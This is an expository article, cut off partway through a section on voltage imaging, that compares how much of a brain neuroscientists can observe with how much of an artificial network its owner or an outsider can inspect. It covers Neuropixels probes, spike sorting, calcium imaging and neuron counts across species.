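# How much of a brain can be observed: neural recording, connectomics and the comparison with frontier AI models

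## What it means to observe a brain or an artificial network

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many connected parts that pass signals to one another, and inspecting a single part reveals little about what the whole will do. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a challenge that neuroscientists and AI researchers share, since both want to explain how mechanisms spread over many neurons produce complex behaviour.

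Neuroscientists can record some of a living brain's neurons for minutes or hours, but to map the contacts between neurons in detail, they have to preserve and slice the brain after death. Someone who has the files of an artificial network can read and change every number in it. The *observability gap* is the difference between what researchers can measure and change in a brain and what they can measure and change in an artificial network. Its size depends on the brain, the network and who is studying them.

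### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Other neurons raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. In most neurons, when the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires a *spike*, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down a long output fibre called the axon. Spikes from a neuron look much alike, so it conveys information mainly through how often and when it fires. Firing rates vary widely. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work towards computer models of whole brains, gives rates of one or two spikes a second for some fruit fly sensory neurons without a stimulus, and more than 200 a second for others responding to one.

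The axon meets other neurons at *synapses*. At a typical synapse, a spike releases a chemical messenger, called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron either more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). The size of this effect is the *synaptic strength*. It changes with experience, and most neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of such changes. Synaptic strength is hard to observe. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is and how large it is, but the strength depends on receptors and other molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the images contain very little information about these.

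A complete record of every spike and synapse would still miss some of the signalling in a nervous system. In the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans*, only a few neurons seem to spike, and the motor neurons appear to rely on smooth changes of voltage. Some neurons also connect through gap junctions, pores that let current pass from cell to cell. Some release neuropeptides, small protein fragments that can act on cells well beyond the nearest synapse, and the worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them.

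### Units, activations and weights

The basic part of an artificial network is the *unit*, which many AI researchers simply call a neuron. It takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from other units, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant b, and applies a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, a, is the unit's *activation*. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are good. In ordinary use after training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

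Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares a network's parameters to a compiled binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Having all the weights is a little like having that binary without its source code. The file contains everything needed to run the program, but a reader still has to work out what the program does.

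The terms used for artificial networks correspond roughly to those used for brains. A unit corresponds to a neuron, an activation to a firing rate, and a weight to a synaptic strength, with the weight's sign indicating excitation or inhibition. Units and neurons sometimes also respond to similar things. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah mentions units for low-level vision that seem to mirror findings from neuroscience. He also mentions "multimodal" units, which respond to the same idea across different kinds of image and which researchers had previously seen only in humans.

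But the two differ in several ways. An activation has no duration. The network computes it once for each input (or, in a language model, once for each piece of text), so nothing in it corresponds to a spike or to the pause between two spikes. A weight is one number, whereas a synapse also has a delay, a rise and decay time, and short-term changes that depend on recent use. Single neurons are also more complicated than artificial units, as *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* acknowledges. The artificial unit above takes one line to write, whereas a 2024 worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe divides each of its 136 neurons into compartments less than two micrometres long and uses 14 types of ion channel, the pores through which current crosses the membrane.

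In both brains and artificial networks, a meaningful feature, such as an edge in an image or the idea of a particular bridge, may be spread across several units, and one unit can respond to several unrelated things. AI researchers call this polysemanticity, and neuroscientists know a similar phenomenon as mixed selectivity. Complete access to the parts therefore doesn't explain how they work together. He and colleagues note, for example, that a map of all the worm's neurons and connections was not enough, by itself, to explain how they produce its behaviour. The rest of this comparison is based on access, which is easier to measure than understanding.

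### Six advantages of the artificial network

Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) briefly lists reasons why his work on artificial networks is easier than a neuroscientist's. By his own account he knew little about neuroscience, but he did know artificial networks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company Olah co-founded, counts him among the first to try systematically to understand their inner workings. Olah reasoned that if brilliant neuroscientists have only begun to understand the brain after decades of work, researchers who study artificial networks should use every advantage they have.

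Anyone running an artificial network can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, and millions of inputs are not unusual. The recordings have no noise, the network does not tire, and a researcher who failed to save something can go back to exactly the same units. Neuroscientists are limited in how many neurons they can record, which ones, and how many stimuli they can present.

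Neuroscientists put great effort into the *connectome*, the map of which neurons connect to which. Olah observes that even with a finished map, they would not know whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. In an artificial network, the weights can be read directly. His description is now a little too stark about excitation and inhibition, because a 2024 model of the whole fly brain used predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide which connections excite and which inhibit. He is still right about strengths, which the model based on the wiring map and a single scaling factor for the entire brain.

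The third advantage, weight-tying, is less general. In a convolutional network, the type that long dominated image recognition, many units are copies that apply the same weights at different places in the image. A researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah compares the roughly 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, with the roughly 1,000 distinct units for early vision in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. A person can study 1,000 units one by one. Language models also reuse the same weights at every position in a text, but large ones have far more distinct units than anyone could study by hand.

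Olah gives particular weight to *feature visualisation*, a technique for separating cause from correlation. Suppose a unit responds to pictures of dogs. It might detect a whole head, an ear, a parting in the fur, or something in the background that tends to accompany dogs. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the unit's activation, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it drove the unit. If only an eye appears, for example, the unit probably detects eyes rather than whole heads. The method needs extra constraints to keep the images legible, and these can also affect what appears. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training an artificial network to stand in for a biological neuron and optimising the image on that network. Olah doubts that this establishes cause in the same way, because parts of the image may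 excite the artificial network without affecting the real neuron.

Intervening inside an artificial network is even easier. Neuroscientists can switch chosen neurons on or off with light by using light-sensitive proteins, a technique called optogenetics that Olah regards as a major advance. In an artificial network, a researcher can set any unit to any value or edit single weights. Olah's examples include removing trees and windows from generated images by silencing units, blinding a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact, and rewriting a large piece of a network from scratch and inserting it back into the network.

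Finally, everyone can study the same artificial network. Olah and his colleagues all knew that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 was a car detector, and he could recognise some units by eye when a researcher elsewhere posted pictures of them. Neuroscientists working on different mice study different neurons, and even a single team soon loses track of a neuron, because probes come out, animals die and cells change. The worm is a partial exception, because its neurons are so regular that researchers can label and identify nearly every one in each new animal. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues cite work in which 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections could differ between worms of the same age and sex.

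Olah sees a further advantage in not having to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of each experiment, although he leaves open whether artificial networks might one day deserve moral concern themselves.

### Seven measures of access

These advantages translate into measures that apply to both brains and artificial networks, though not one to one. Recording all units for any number of inputs is a single advantage in an artificial network, but in a brain it splits into three problems: recording enough neurons, recording them fast enough and recording them for long enough. Methods that do well on one tend to do badly on another. A 2023 experiment by Atanas and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues summarise, shows why a single measure is not enough. The team filmed about 60 freely moving worms and followed about 150 neurons in the head of each, half the animal's total. But they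 took only 1.7 images a second, too few to follow fast signals, and recorded each worm for 16 minutes of a life of roughly two weeks.

A wiring map can show which connections exist without showing how strong they are, so connections and their strengths need separate measures. Optimised inputs and direct manipulation both count as intervention. Weight-tying gets no measure because it makes a network easier to understand without changing access to it.

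| Measure | In a brain | In an artificial network, for someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of neurons recorded at the same time | Every unit |
| Time resolution | Samples per second from each neuron, and whether they reveal single spikes | Every step of the computation |
| Duration | Length of recording from one individual | As long as the computing budget lasts |
| Wiring | Share of neurons and synapses on the map | Complete |
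| Connection strengths | Sign and strength of each synapse | Every weight, exactly |
| Intervention | Which neurons researchers can drive or silence, and how precisely | Any unit or weight, reversibly |
| Repeatability | Whether anyone can measure the same individual again, unchanged | Identical copies for everyone with the file |

Coverage needs a denominator, and for most animals that number is softer than it looks.

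| Animal | Neurons | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, hermaphrodite |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 to 140,000 | Brain |
| Fruit fly | 166,691 | Brain and nerve cord of one adult male |
| Mouse | about 50 to 70 million | Brain, depending on strain |
| Human | about 61 to 99 billion | Brain; the customary figure is 86 billion |

Only the worm's figure is a settled count. *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* gives 20 neurons in the pharynx, the feeding organ, and 282 in the rest of the body. The fly's figure comes from the wiring map in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) rounds it to "over 166,000". The fly's brain alone has 130,000 to 140,000 neurons, so the count depends heavily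 on whether it includes the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord. Most authors give 100,000 neurons for the larval zebrafish, but Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project to map one fish's brain and record its activity, gives about 140,000 for a six-day-old animal.

Researchers estimate the number of neurons in a mammal's brain by grinding it into a suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that belong to neurons, counting a small sample under a microscope and multiplying up. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* (Valério-Gomes, Guimarães and colleagues, 2018) used this method and reported 50.5 million neurons for one common laboratory mouse strain, while earlier work with the same method had found about 70 million in another. A recording of one million neurons would cover 2 per cent of the smaller total and 1.4 per cent of the larger.

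The estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons rests on little data. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains, which found a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With four brains, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true mean is 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women found 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no convincing explanation for the difference. The uncertainty matters little for coverage, since recordings of single neurons in people reach a tiny fraction of the total on any of these estimates.

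### The owner's view and the outsider's view

The right-hand column of the table of measures applies to someone who has the network's weights. Olah had them, and anyone else could get them, because the network he used as his main example was public. People often extend his comparison to AI in general, but doing so conflates two different questions.

The owner of an artificial network can observe everything in it, so the network gets full marks on all seven measures by construction. Progress in neuroscience can make brains more observable and narrow the gap, but never reverse it. The open questions are how quickly the gap shrinks, for which animals, and on which measures.

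The other question compares a brain with a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, as seen from outside the company that developed it. Most of these companies keep their models' weights private, so an outsider typically has only *black-box* access. They can type something in and read the output, perhaps with a few internal numbers such as the probabilities of possible next words. This makes their position more like a psychologist's than a neuroscientist's, and they score zero or close to it on coverage, wiring and connection strengths. They can repeat a test many times, but only while the company keeps that version of the model available.

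This comparison is unsettled because how much can be observed could change on either side, for different reasons. Physics and biology limit what neuroscientists can record, because tissue scatters light, probes damage cells, and animals die. What outsiders can observe of a frontier model depends mostly on what a company decides to release, and the company could expand or restrict that access in a day. *Open-weight* models, whose weights anyone may download, put outsiders in the owner's position, but how much that helps depends on whether findings from those models also hold for the strongest closed ones.

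Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people hope brain research will lead to AI systems with an architecture like our own, which might be easier to align with human values. Part of the appeal is that researchers could check such a system's workings against a brain they already understood, which would require access to both.

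## Recording spikes with high-density electrode probes

Neuroscientists mostly use electrodes, small conductors that measure voltage, to detect single spikes in a living brain. The most exact method, the patch clamp, seals a glass pipette onto the membrane of one neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues note that such a recording usually lasts minutes or hours before the cell deteriorates. An electrode in the fluid between cells gets a weaker signal, but it can detect spikes from several neurons without touching any of them. Engineers can fit thousands of these electrodes on one device.

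### How an electrode outside a cell picks up spikes

When a neuron fires, ions flow through its membrane, and the current slightly changes the voltage in the surrounding fluid. The change is typically tens to hundreds of microvolts next to the cell and fades within roughly a tenth of a millimetre. In *Neuropixels 2.0*, Steinmetz, Aydin and colleagues (2021) measured about 7 microvolts of noise from the electronics in their probe, a thin silicon needle covered in electrodes. Only neurons close to the needle produce signals that stand out from the noise.

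Electrode arrays take 10,000 to 50,000 readings a second, so they record a one-millisecond spike as a curve of 10 to 50 points. The recordings also contain slower voltage swings produced by many cells together, which researchers filter out first.

The electrodes on these probes, usually called sites, are 15 to 20 micrometres apart, about the width of a neuron's cell body. One spike therefore reaches several sites, often more than a dozen according to *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes*. Each site also picks up every active neuron nearby, and, as Musacchio, in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, explains, the signals add up. The voltage on site i at time t is roughly

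Vᵢ(t) = Σₙ Σₛ Wₙᵢ(t − s) + noise

where Wₙᵢ is the waveform that a spike from neuron n leaves on site i, and the inner sum runs over the times s at which that neuron fired. Researchers measure only the left-hand side. They have to infer how many neurons there are, what their waveforms look like and when each one fired. This is called *spike sorting*.

Having many recording sites makes it feasible to tell nearby neurons apart. Suppose one neuron lies just above a site and another just below it. Their spikes may look identical at that site, but the upper neuron's spikes are stronger at the sites above, and the lower neuron's are stronger at the sites below.

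### Spike sorting and its errors

*Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version of a program that many laboratories use to sort spikes. Kilosort4 first filters the voltage traces and corrects for movement between brain and probe. It then compares the recording with generic spike shapes centred at 1,536 positions along a Neuropixels probe and collects possible spikes. It groups similar ones to build templates, each of which is an average pattern across neighbouring sites.

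Next, the program finds the template that best fits a stretch of the recording, subtracts it, and searches what is left for more spikes. This separates spikes that overlap. If a large spike from one neuron coincides with a small spike from another, the combined curve may resemble neither, but the small spike reappears once the program subtracts the large one.

Kilosort4 then discards the templates and groups the detected spikes again. It links each spike to the ones most similar to it, deliberately divides the spikes into too many clusters, and then merges clusters that appear to come from the same neuron. If the spikes from two clusters form two distinct humps along the line that best separates them, they probably come from different neurons. The program also uses the refractory period, the millisecond or two after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. If spikes from one cluster almost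 never occur that close to spikes from the other, both clusters probably belong to the same neuron.

Sorting can still assign a neuron spikes it did not fire, miss spikes it did fire, merge two similar neurons, or split one neuron in two. These errors are hard to count because nobody knows the true spike times in an ordinary recording. The Simons Foundation (2021) reported that scientists were struggling to work out how best to assess accuracy.

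Pachitariu and colleagues used simulations to address the problem. They took waveforms from real recordings, generated spikes for 600 artificial neurons, added noise and movement, and scored each program's match to each neuron as one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. Kilosort4 generally scored above 0.8 on 80 to 90 per cent of the neurons, against about 50 per cent for the closest competitor outside the Kilosort family. A program can score 0.8 on a neuron while missing one in ten of its spikes and having a false positive rate of 10 per cent.

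The result also depends on what the simulation includes. *KIASORT*, which presents a rival to Kilosort4, tested both programs on simulated neurons, varying how much the drift differed from neuron to neuron. Kilosort4 did about as well as the rival when the neurons moved together, but fell further behind as their movements became more varied.

### Neuropixels probes

Musacchio cites an estimate that the number of neurons recorded at once doubled about every seven years from the 1950s. For much of that time, wiring limited this growth because each electrode needed its own wire to a chip that amplified and digitised the signal. Neuropixels probes put the electrodes and the chip on a single piece of silicon.

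High-density probes have far more recording sites than *channels*, the paths that carry data off the probe. According to *Multiregion neuronal activity*, Neuropixels 1.0 has 960 sites and 384 channels. Researchers use switches on the probe to choose which 384 sites to read, so they can survey a long stretch of brain without moving the probe, but they can't record from every site at once.

Version 2.0 kept the 384 channels. Its largest form spreads 5,120 sites over four parallel needles, or shanks. Steinmetz and colleagues also shrank the hardware to about a third of its earlier size, so two probes and their connector weigh about 1.1 grams. A load of around 3 grams doesn't impede a mouse's behaviour.

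The recording sites are staggered in version 1.0, but version 2.0 has them in two straight columns with smaller gaps, which helps software correct for drift. The brain tends to slide along a probe rather than across it, because tissue resists sideways movement. A neuron that moves away from one site therefore usually reaches another, and software can realign the data.

To test the correction, the team moved probes up and down by a known amount in awake mice. Before correction, the average correlation between measured firing rates and probe position was 0.22. Afterwards it was 0.07, close to the 0.04 expected by chance. Similar software matched neurons from one day to the next. To check the matches, the researchers compared how neurons responded to a set of images on two days. In one example, the responses of 216 of 217 neurons were closer to their own earlier responses than to those of their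 nearest neighbour. The team followed some neurons for more than two months, whereas most earlier devices could follow only one or two dozen neurons for weeks, according to The Transmitter's *mini probe records neuronal activity in mouse brain over months*.

Several later probes extend this design. Neuropixels Ultra packs its sites 6 micrometres apart. The preprint *Ultra-high density electrodes improve detection, yield, and cell type specificity* (2023) reports about three times as many visually responsive neurons from mouse visual cortex, and unexpectedly small spikes that earlier work had not reported. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe with the shank lengthened from 10 to 45 millimetres, enough to reach most of a macaque's brain. This probe has 4,416 sites and, again, 384 channels. Another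 variant, Neuropixels Opto, can also stimulate neurons with light.

The biggest increase in channels came in July 2026. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that keeps the four shanks and 5,120 sites of version 2.0 but has enough electronics to read 1,536 sites at once.

### The largest simultaneous recordings

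Zanichelli and colleagues say high-density probes can record at most several thousand neurons at once. Research teams mostly report lower counts for particular experiments.

| Animal | Probes | Channels | Neurons recorded at once | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 2 Quad Base | 3,072 | 1,139 on average, over 40 sessions | Chang and colleagues |
| Macaque | 6 long-shank | 2,304 | 1,012 | Trautmann and colleagues |
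| Macaque | 7 long-shank | 2,688 | 783 | Trautmann and colleagues |
| Macaque | 3 long-shank | 1,152 | 673 | Trautmann and colleagues |

Seven probes yielded fewer neurons than six, which Trautmann and colleagues attribute to imperfect recording conditions on both occasions. They also recorded 3,029 neurons with a single probe by switching between five groups of sites in separate blocks of trials. That figure is the total the probe reached in one experiment, not the number it recorded simultaneously.

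Counts also depend on how strictly researchers define a neuron. The figure of 1,139 includes every cluster that Kilosort4 labelled as good, and the team applied further tests before some analyses. Even if each cluster is one neuron, the total is only about two of every 100,000 neurons in a mouse's brain.

### A brain-wide map from 139 mice

Combining many recordings gives much larger totals. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, had 12 laboratories train mice on the same task and record from different parts of the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 139 mice, 459 sessions and 699 probe insertions. The probes passed through 279 brain areas, mostly on one side of the brain.

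In each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a small wheel with its front paws to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The pattern was sometimes faint or absent. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials, the pattern was four times as likely to be on one side as the other, so a mouse could guess from recent experience. When the pattern was absent, the mice still chose correctly on 58.7 per cent of trials.

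Signals about the pattern appeared first in the classical visual areas and then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Activity related to the coming choice was much more widespread, extending from the cortex to the cerebellum, and the researchers could tell from nearly every area whether the mouse had just received a reward. These findings count against the idea that only a few brain systems handle such a decision, but they do not show that every area contributes, because some of the activity may reflect movements such as licking. The task explained only a small part of the activity of single neurons.

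Spike sorting produced 621,733 units. The paper's summary calls them all neurons, but many were clusters of spikes from several cells. After checks on spike size, missed spikes and refractory-period violations, 75,708 well-isolated neurons remained, or 12 per cent of the units.

Each mouse had at most two probes in its brain at a time, so the average session contributed about 165 of these neurons. Pooling the sessions is a good way to find out what kinds of signal occur in each area. It cannot show how two neurons from different sessions influence each other, or whether they vary together from trial to trial, because nobody recorded them at the same time. If all 459 sessions were the same size, only about 0.2 per cent of the pairs among the 75,708 neurons would come from the same session.

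Simultaneous recording can show how the combined activity of a group of neurons changes during a single trial. Trautmann and colleagues, for example, recorded 203 neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex while the monkey judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Seventeen of these neurons responded to the location of the left-hand target. Their combined activity drifted up or down as the monkey weighed the evidence, following a different path on each trial. Averaging over many trials would have hidden these paths, and recording the 17 neurons one at a time on different days could not have shown them either.

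Chang and colleagues measured the loss more directly. They looked for pairs of neurons in which the past activity of one helped predict the activity of the other, then repeated the analysis as if they had used smaller probes. One large recording contained more of these links than four smaller ones with the same total number of channels. Separate recordings would have missed many of the links, which are statistical and don't prove that one neuron drives the other.

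A researcher can rerun the same input through an artificial network and record the remaining units later, but a mouse never repeats a trial exactly.

### Single neurons in people

Researchers have also used Neuropixels 1.0 in people. Its shank is 24 micrometres thick, which makes it difficult to push through the dura, the tough membrane around a primate's brain. Its 10-millimetre length limits it to regions near the surface. Surgeons can insert one during an operation that already exposes the brain, so the patient's treatment determines where the probe can go and how long it can stay. The probe has 384 recording channels, as in a mouse.

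Implanted brain-computer interfaces, which let paralysed people control a computer with their neural activity, can record for much longer. Many have used the Utah array, which *Advances in Neural Recording and Stimulation Integrated Circuits* describes as a grid of 100 silicon electrodes. Trautmann and colleagues give a limit of 256 channels for arrays of this general kind, which record at fixed depths near the brain's surface and cannot be moved once implanted. The implant that the company Neuralink first put into a volunteer in January 2024 has 1,024 electrodes.

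An electrode may pick up several neurons or none, so the number of electrodes is not the number of neurons recorded. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, invasive recordings in people capture thousands of neurons at best. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a recording of 1,000 would cover one in 86 million.

### What probes do well, and which neurons they miss

Probes are most useful when timing matters and the relevant neurons are deep in the brain. Chang and colleagues trained mice to lick at a spout as it moved through seven positions. On 30 per cent of trials the spout unexpectedly jumped backwards, and the mouse had to change course. The team analysed the spikes in steps of 2.5 milliseconds and found that signs of the change appeared first in the part of the motor cortex that controls the tongue and jaw, then in a second motor area, and later in the superior colliculus,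 a structure in the midbrain.

But the neurons that probes record are a biased sample. They lie along a few thin tracks, and neurons that rarely fire are easy to miss. Meshulam and colleagues warn that sorting may be harder where cells are densely packed. Their regular grid of insertions collected more neurons from large areas than from small ones. Neuropixels Ultra detected small spikes, which suggests that older probes missed some cells entirely. *Neuropixels reveal laminar microcircuit organization in monkey V1 in vivo* raises a similar concern about cells with small bodies in the visual cortex. More probes of the same type would not remove this bias. Spikes alone reveal little about a neuron's chemistry, and Meshulam and colleagues did not try to identify each cell's neurotransmitter.

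Implanted probes can keep recording for months. Steinmetz and colleagues recorded up to 309 days after surgery, and 20 of their 21 implanted animals gave usable data until the experimenters chose to stop. In *An approach for long-term, multi-probe Neuropixels recordings in unrestrained rats*, Luo, Bondy and colleagues (2020) recorded hundreds of units for months, but the yield depended systematically on where in the brain the probe was.

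*SCREWx* (Cheng, DeWeese and colleagues, 2026) points out that weight limits how many probes a small animal can carry while moving freely. Holding the head still allows heavier equipment but restricts behaviour. Every shank also displaces tissue and can cause inflammation around it. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that covering a significant part of the human brain this way would take more implants than is feasible, and that the tissue's response to so many would rule it out.

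## Imaging activity with light, up to nearly whole brains of small animals

Light can reach neurons without displacing tissue. The neurons need an *indicator*, a molecule whose brightness changes with their activity. Researchers usually add a gene to the animal's DNA so that its neurons make the indicator. A microscope can then film thousands of neurons at once, including quiet ones that an electrode would probably miss. In a few small animals, imaging has raised coverage from scattered neurons to most of the brain, though usually at speeds too low to show single spikes.

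### How calcium imaging turns spikes into brightness

A resting neuron contains very little free calcium. When it fires, channels in its membrane open and calcium flows in. *Calcium imaging* uses proteins that become brighter when they bind this calcium, most often a green one called GCaMP. The cell then pumps the calcium out, and the glow fades over several hundred milliseconds or longer.

Software finds the outline of each cell in the film, averages the pixels inside it and compares the brightness F with a baseline F₀. As a rough approximation,

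(F − F₀)/F₀ = A Σₛ e^(−(t − s)/τ) + noise

where the sum runs over the times s of the neuron's earlier spikes, A is the jump in brightness per spike, and τ is the time the glow takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its peak.

Programs can infer from this curve the spikes that probably caused it, but they struggle with spikes that are close together. Suppose τ is one second. Half a second after the first of two spikes, the signal is only about 5 per cent weaker if they came 10 milliseconds apart than if they came 100 milliseconds apart, and noise can easily hide such a difference. The curve also shows little about voltage changes that don't lead to a spike, so a silent neuron under strong inhibition looks much like one at rest.

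Many large recordings confine the indicator to the cell nucleus, which blurs the timing further. This makes each neuron a separate round spot, which helps greatly where cells touch, but it can hide fast or small changes in activity. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* uses a nuclear indicator despite this limitation because it makes single neurons much easier to tell apart.

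### Two-photon and light-sheet microscopes

An ordinary fluorescence microscope also lights up the tissue above and below the layer in focus, and in a brain full of glowing cells this background light obscures the image. A *two-photon microscope* avoids this by using an infrared laser. An indicator molecule glows only if it absorbs two infrared photons at almost the same instant, which rarely happens except where the beam is focused to a point. Scanning this point through the tissue is slow, but the microscope can assign all the light it collects to the point's current position, even if the light scatters on its way out. Infrared light also travels further through tissue than visible light, and Zanichelli and colleagues give a working depth of 600 to 800 micrometres in a mouse's brain.

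A *light-sheet microscope* illuminates one thin layer from the side while a camera photographs the whole layer from above. Böhm, Wang and Kawashima (2026), in *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy*, point out that only the camera limits how fast a single layer can be imaged. To film a volume, the microscope has to image one layer after another. For *ZAPBench* (2025), a dataset from a six-day-old zebrafish, one sheet of light entered from the left side of the head and another from the front, between the eyes. The microscope moved up 4 micrometres after each image and covered the brain about once a second.

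This works only if light can cross the brain and get out without scattering much, so researchers started with transparent animals. A larval zebrafish has a translucent brain about 0.5 millimetres wide, 1 millimetre long and 0.3 millimetres deep, and mutants without pigment are clearer still. Larvae also take in oxygen through their skin, so they can stay awake in a block of gel. The fish can see the laser, however, which is a problem in experiments on vision. Two-photon microscopes avoid this by using infrared light, but the fish's eyes absorb it, and too much can kill the animal.

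*Light beads microscopy* makes two-photon imaging much faster. It splits each laser pulse into a series of weaker pulses that arrive nanoseconds apart and focus at different depths. Light from each depth reaches a fast detector at a different time, so a single sweep across the tissue captures many layers. *High-speed whole-brain imaging in Drosophila* describes a version for fruit flies.

### Fish, worms, flies and mice

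The largest calcium recordings differ widely in coverage and speed.

| Animal | What researchers recorded | Volumes per second | Restraint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | Over 70,000 neurons | About 1 | Head fixed | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Roundworm | About 150 neurons | 1.7 | Free to crawl | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Adult fly | Single neurons in the top third of the central brain | Over 10 | Head fixed | *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* |
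| Adult fly | Whole brain, without separating every cell | 28 | Head fixed | *High-speed whole-brain imaging in Drosophila* |
| Mouse | Up to 1 million neurons in the cortex | 2 | Head fixed | Zanichelli and colleagues |

**Zebrafish.** In 2013 Ahrens and colleagues filmed about 80,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, roughly 80 per cent of its brain, once a second. Later light-sheet microscopes reached 4 volumes a second. Much faster imaging has covered less of the brain, and a microscope that recorded almost 26 volumes a second captured only about 6,000 neurons.

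The ZAPBench recording in the table lasted about two hours. The fish, with its head fixed, saw moving stripes, drifting dots and flashes of light in nine conditions. Electrodes recorded signals from its motor nerves, and the scene moved in response to its attempts to swim. The dataset has since become a benchmark for models that predict brain activity.

Filming a fish that swims freely is much harder. Larvae can dart at up to 10 centimetres a second and turn at nearly two rotations a second. Some microscopes keep the fish in view by moving its chamber in the opposite direction, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence that this makes the fish swim more slowly, less often and over shorter distances.

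Zebrafish also become harder to see through after a few weeks, but *Danionella*, a related fish about a centimetre long, stays transparent as an adult. Hamilton (2026) reported in *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* that a leading brain research centre was shifting from fruit flies to this fish.

**Worms.** The worm is the only animal in the table that moved freely. Tracking systems can follow it as it crawls, but its soft body bends, so its neurons also shift relative to one another. Researchers therefore have to match each spot from one image to the next, then work out which of the worm's named neurons it is. A strain called NeuroPAL helps with identification. Its neurons carry different combinations of fluorescent proteins, so researchers can identify nearly every cell by its colour and position. These colours don't change with activity, so recording activity also requires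 a calcium indicator.

Recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons because researchers usually film the head, and the other neurons lie along the body. Bright light harms the worm over time. Sessions typically last 5 to 15 minutes, and repeating them over several days can yield a few hours of recordings from one animal.

**Flies.** A fruit fly's brain has only about half the volume of a zebrafish larva's, but the air-filled breathing tubes running throughout it scatter and distort light. Two-photon imaging through the intact outer shell is often poor beyond a depth of a tenth of a millimetre. According to *Lighting Up Ca2+ Dynamics in Animal Models*, a review of calcium imaging, researchers usually reach the adult brain by surgery. The cell bodies are also tiny, mostly 2 to 6 micrometres across.

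Researchers have worked around this by giving up either single-cell resolution or coverage. *Fast near-whole–brain imaging in adult Drosophila* describes a light-field microscope, which captures several depths in one exposure and reconstructs them afterwards. It imaged most of the brain more than 100 times a second but could not separate individual cells. The recording of the top third of the central brain separated most cells but left out the Kenyon cells, a large group involved in memory, because they made too little of the indicator.

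Light beads microscopy imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, or the central brain alone 60 times a second, and revealed fast responses to sound that slower imaging had missed. It required removing breathing tubes first. Zanichelli and colleagues give its depth resolution as about 10 micrometres, which is more than the width of most of the cell bodies, so it did not give a separate signal for each neuron.

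Long recordings of flies cover only small numbers of neurons. One team filmed bright cells near the surface continuously for 12 hours. Another filmed for 30 seconds every five minutes for a week, for a total of more than 15 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest increasing coverage without looking so deep. Most of a fly's cell bodies lie in an outer rind around the brain, so researchers could film the rind and later use a wiring map of the same animal to trace where each cell leads.

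**Mice.** Manley and colleagues published the million-neuron recording in 2024, using light beads microscopy across the upper surface of the cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues use a count of about 8.6 million neurons for the mouse neocortex, which means the recording covered around 12 per cent of them. It did not include the cerebellum, which has about 52 million neurons, most of the brain's total.

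A curved glass window that replaces the top of the skull can stay clear for at least 11 weeks, so researchers can image the same brain repeatedly. However, nobody has systematically measured how much imaging the brain can tolerate through it. In a smaller area of visual cortex, researchers filmed about 75,000 neurons in 14 sessions of 80 minutes before mapping the wiring of the same tissue.

A mouse with its head fixed can run on a treadmill and explore a virtual world on a screen, but it can't build a nest or fight. A two-photon microscope weighing less than 3 grams lets mice move around while it records from about 1,000 neurons, which is about 0.1 per cent of the number in the largest recording from a head-fixed mouse.

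### Voltage imaging at the speed of spikes

*Voltage imaging* uses indicators that sit in the cell's membrane and change brightness with the voltage across it. They respond within milliseconds or less and also show inhibition and other voltage changes below the spike threshold.

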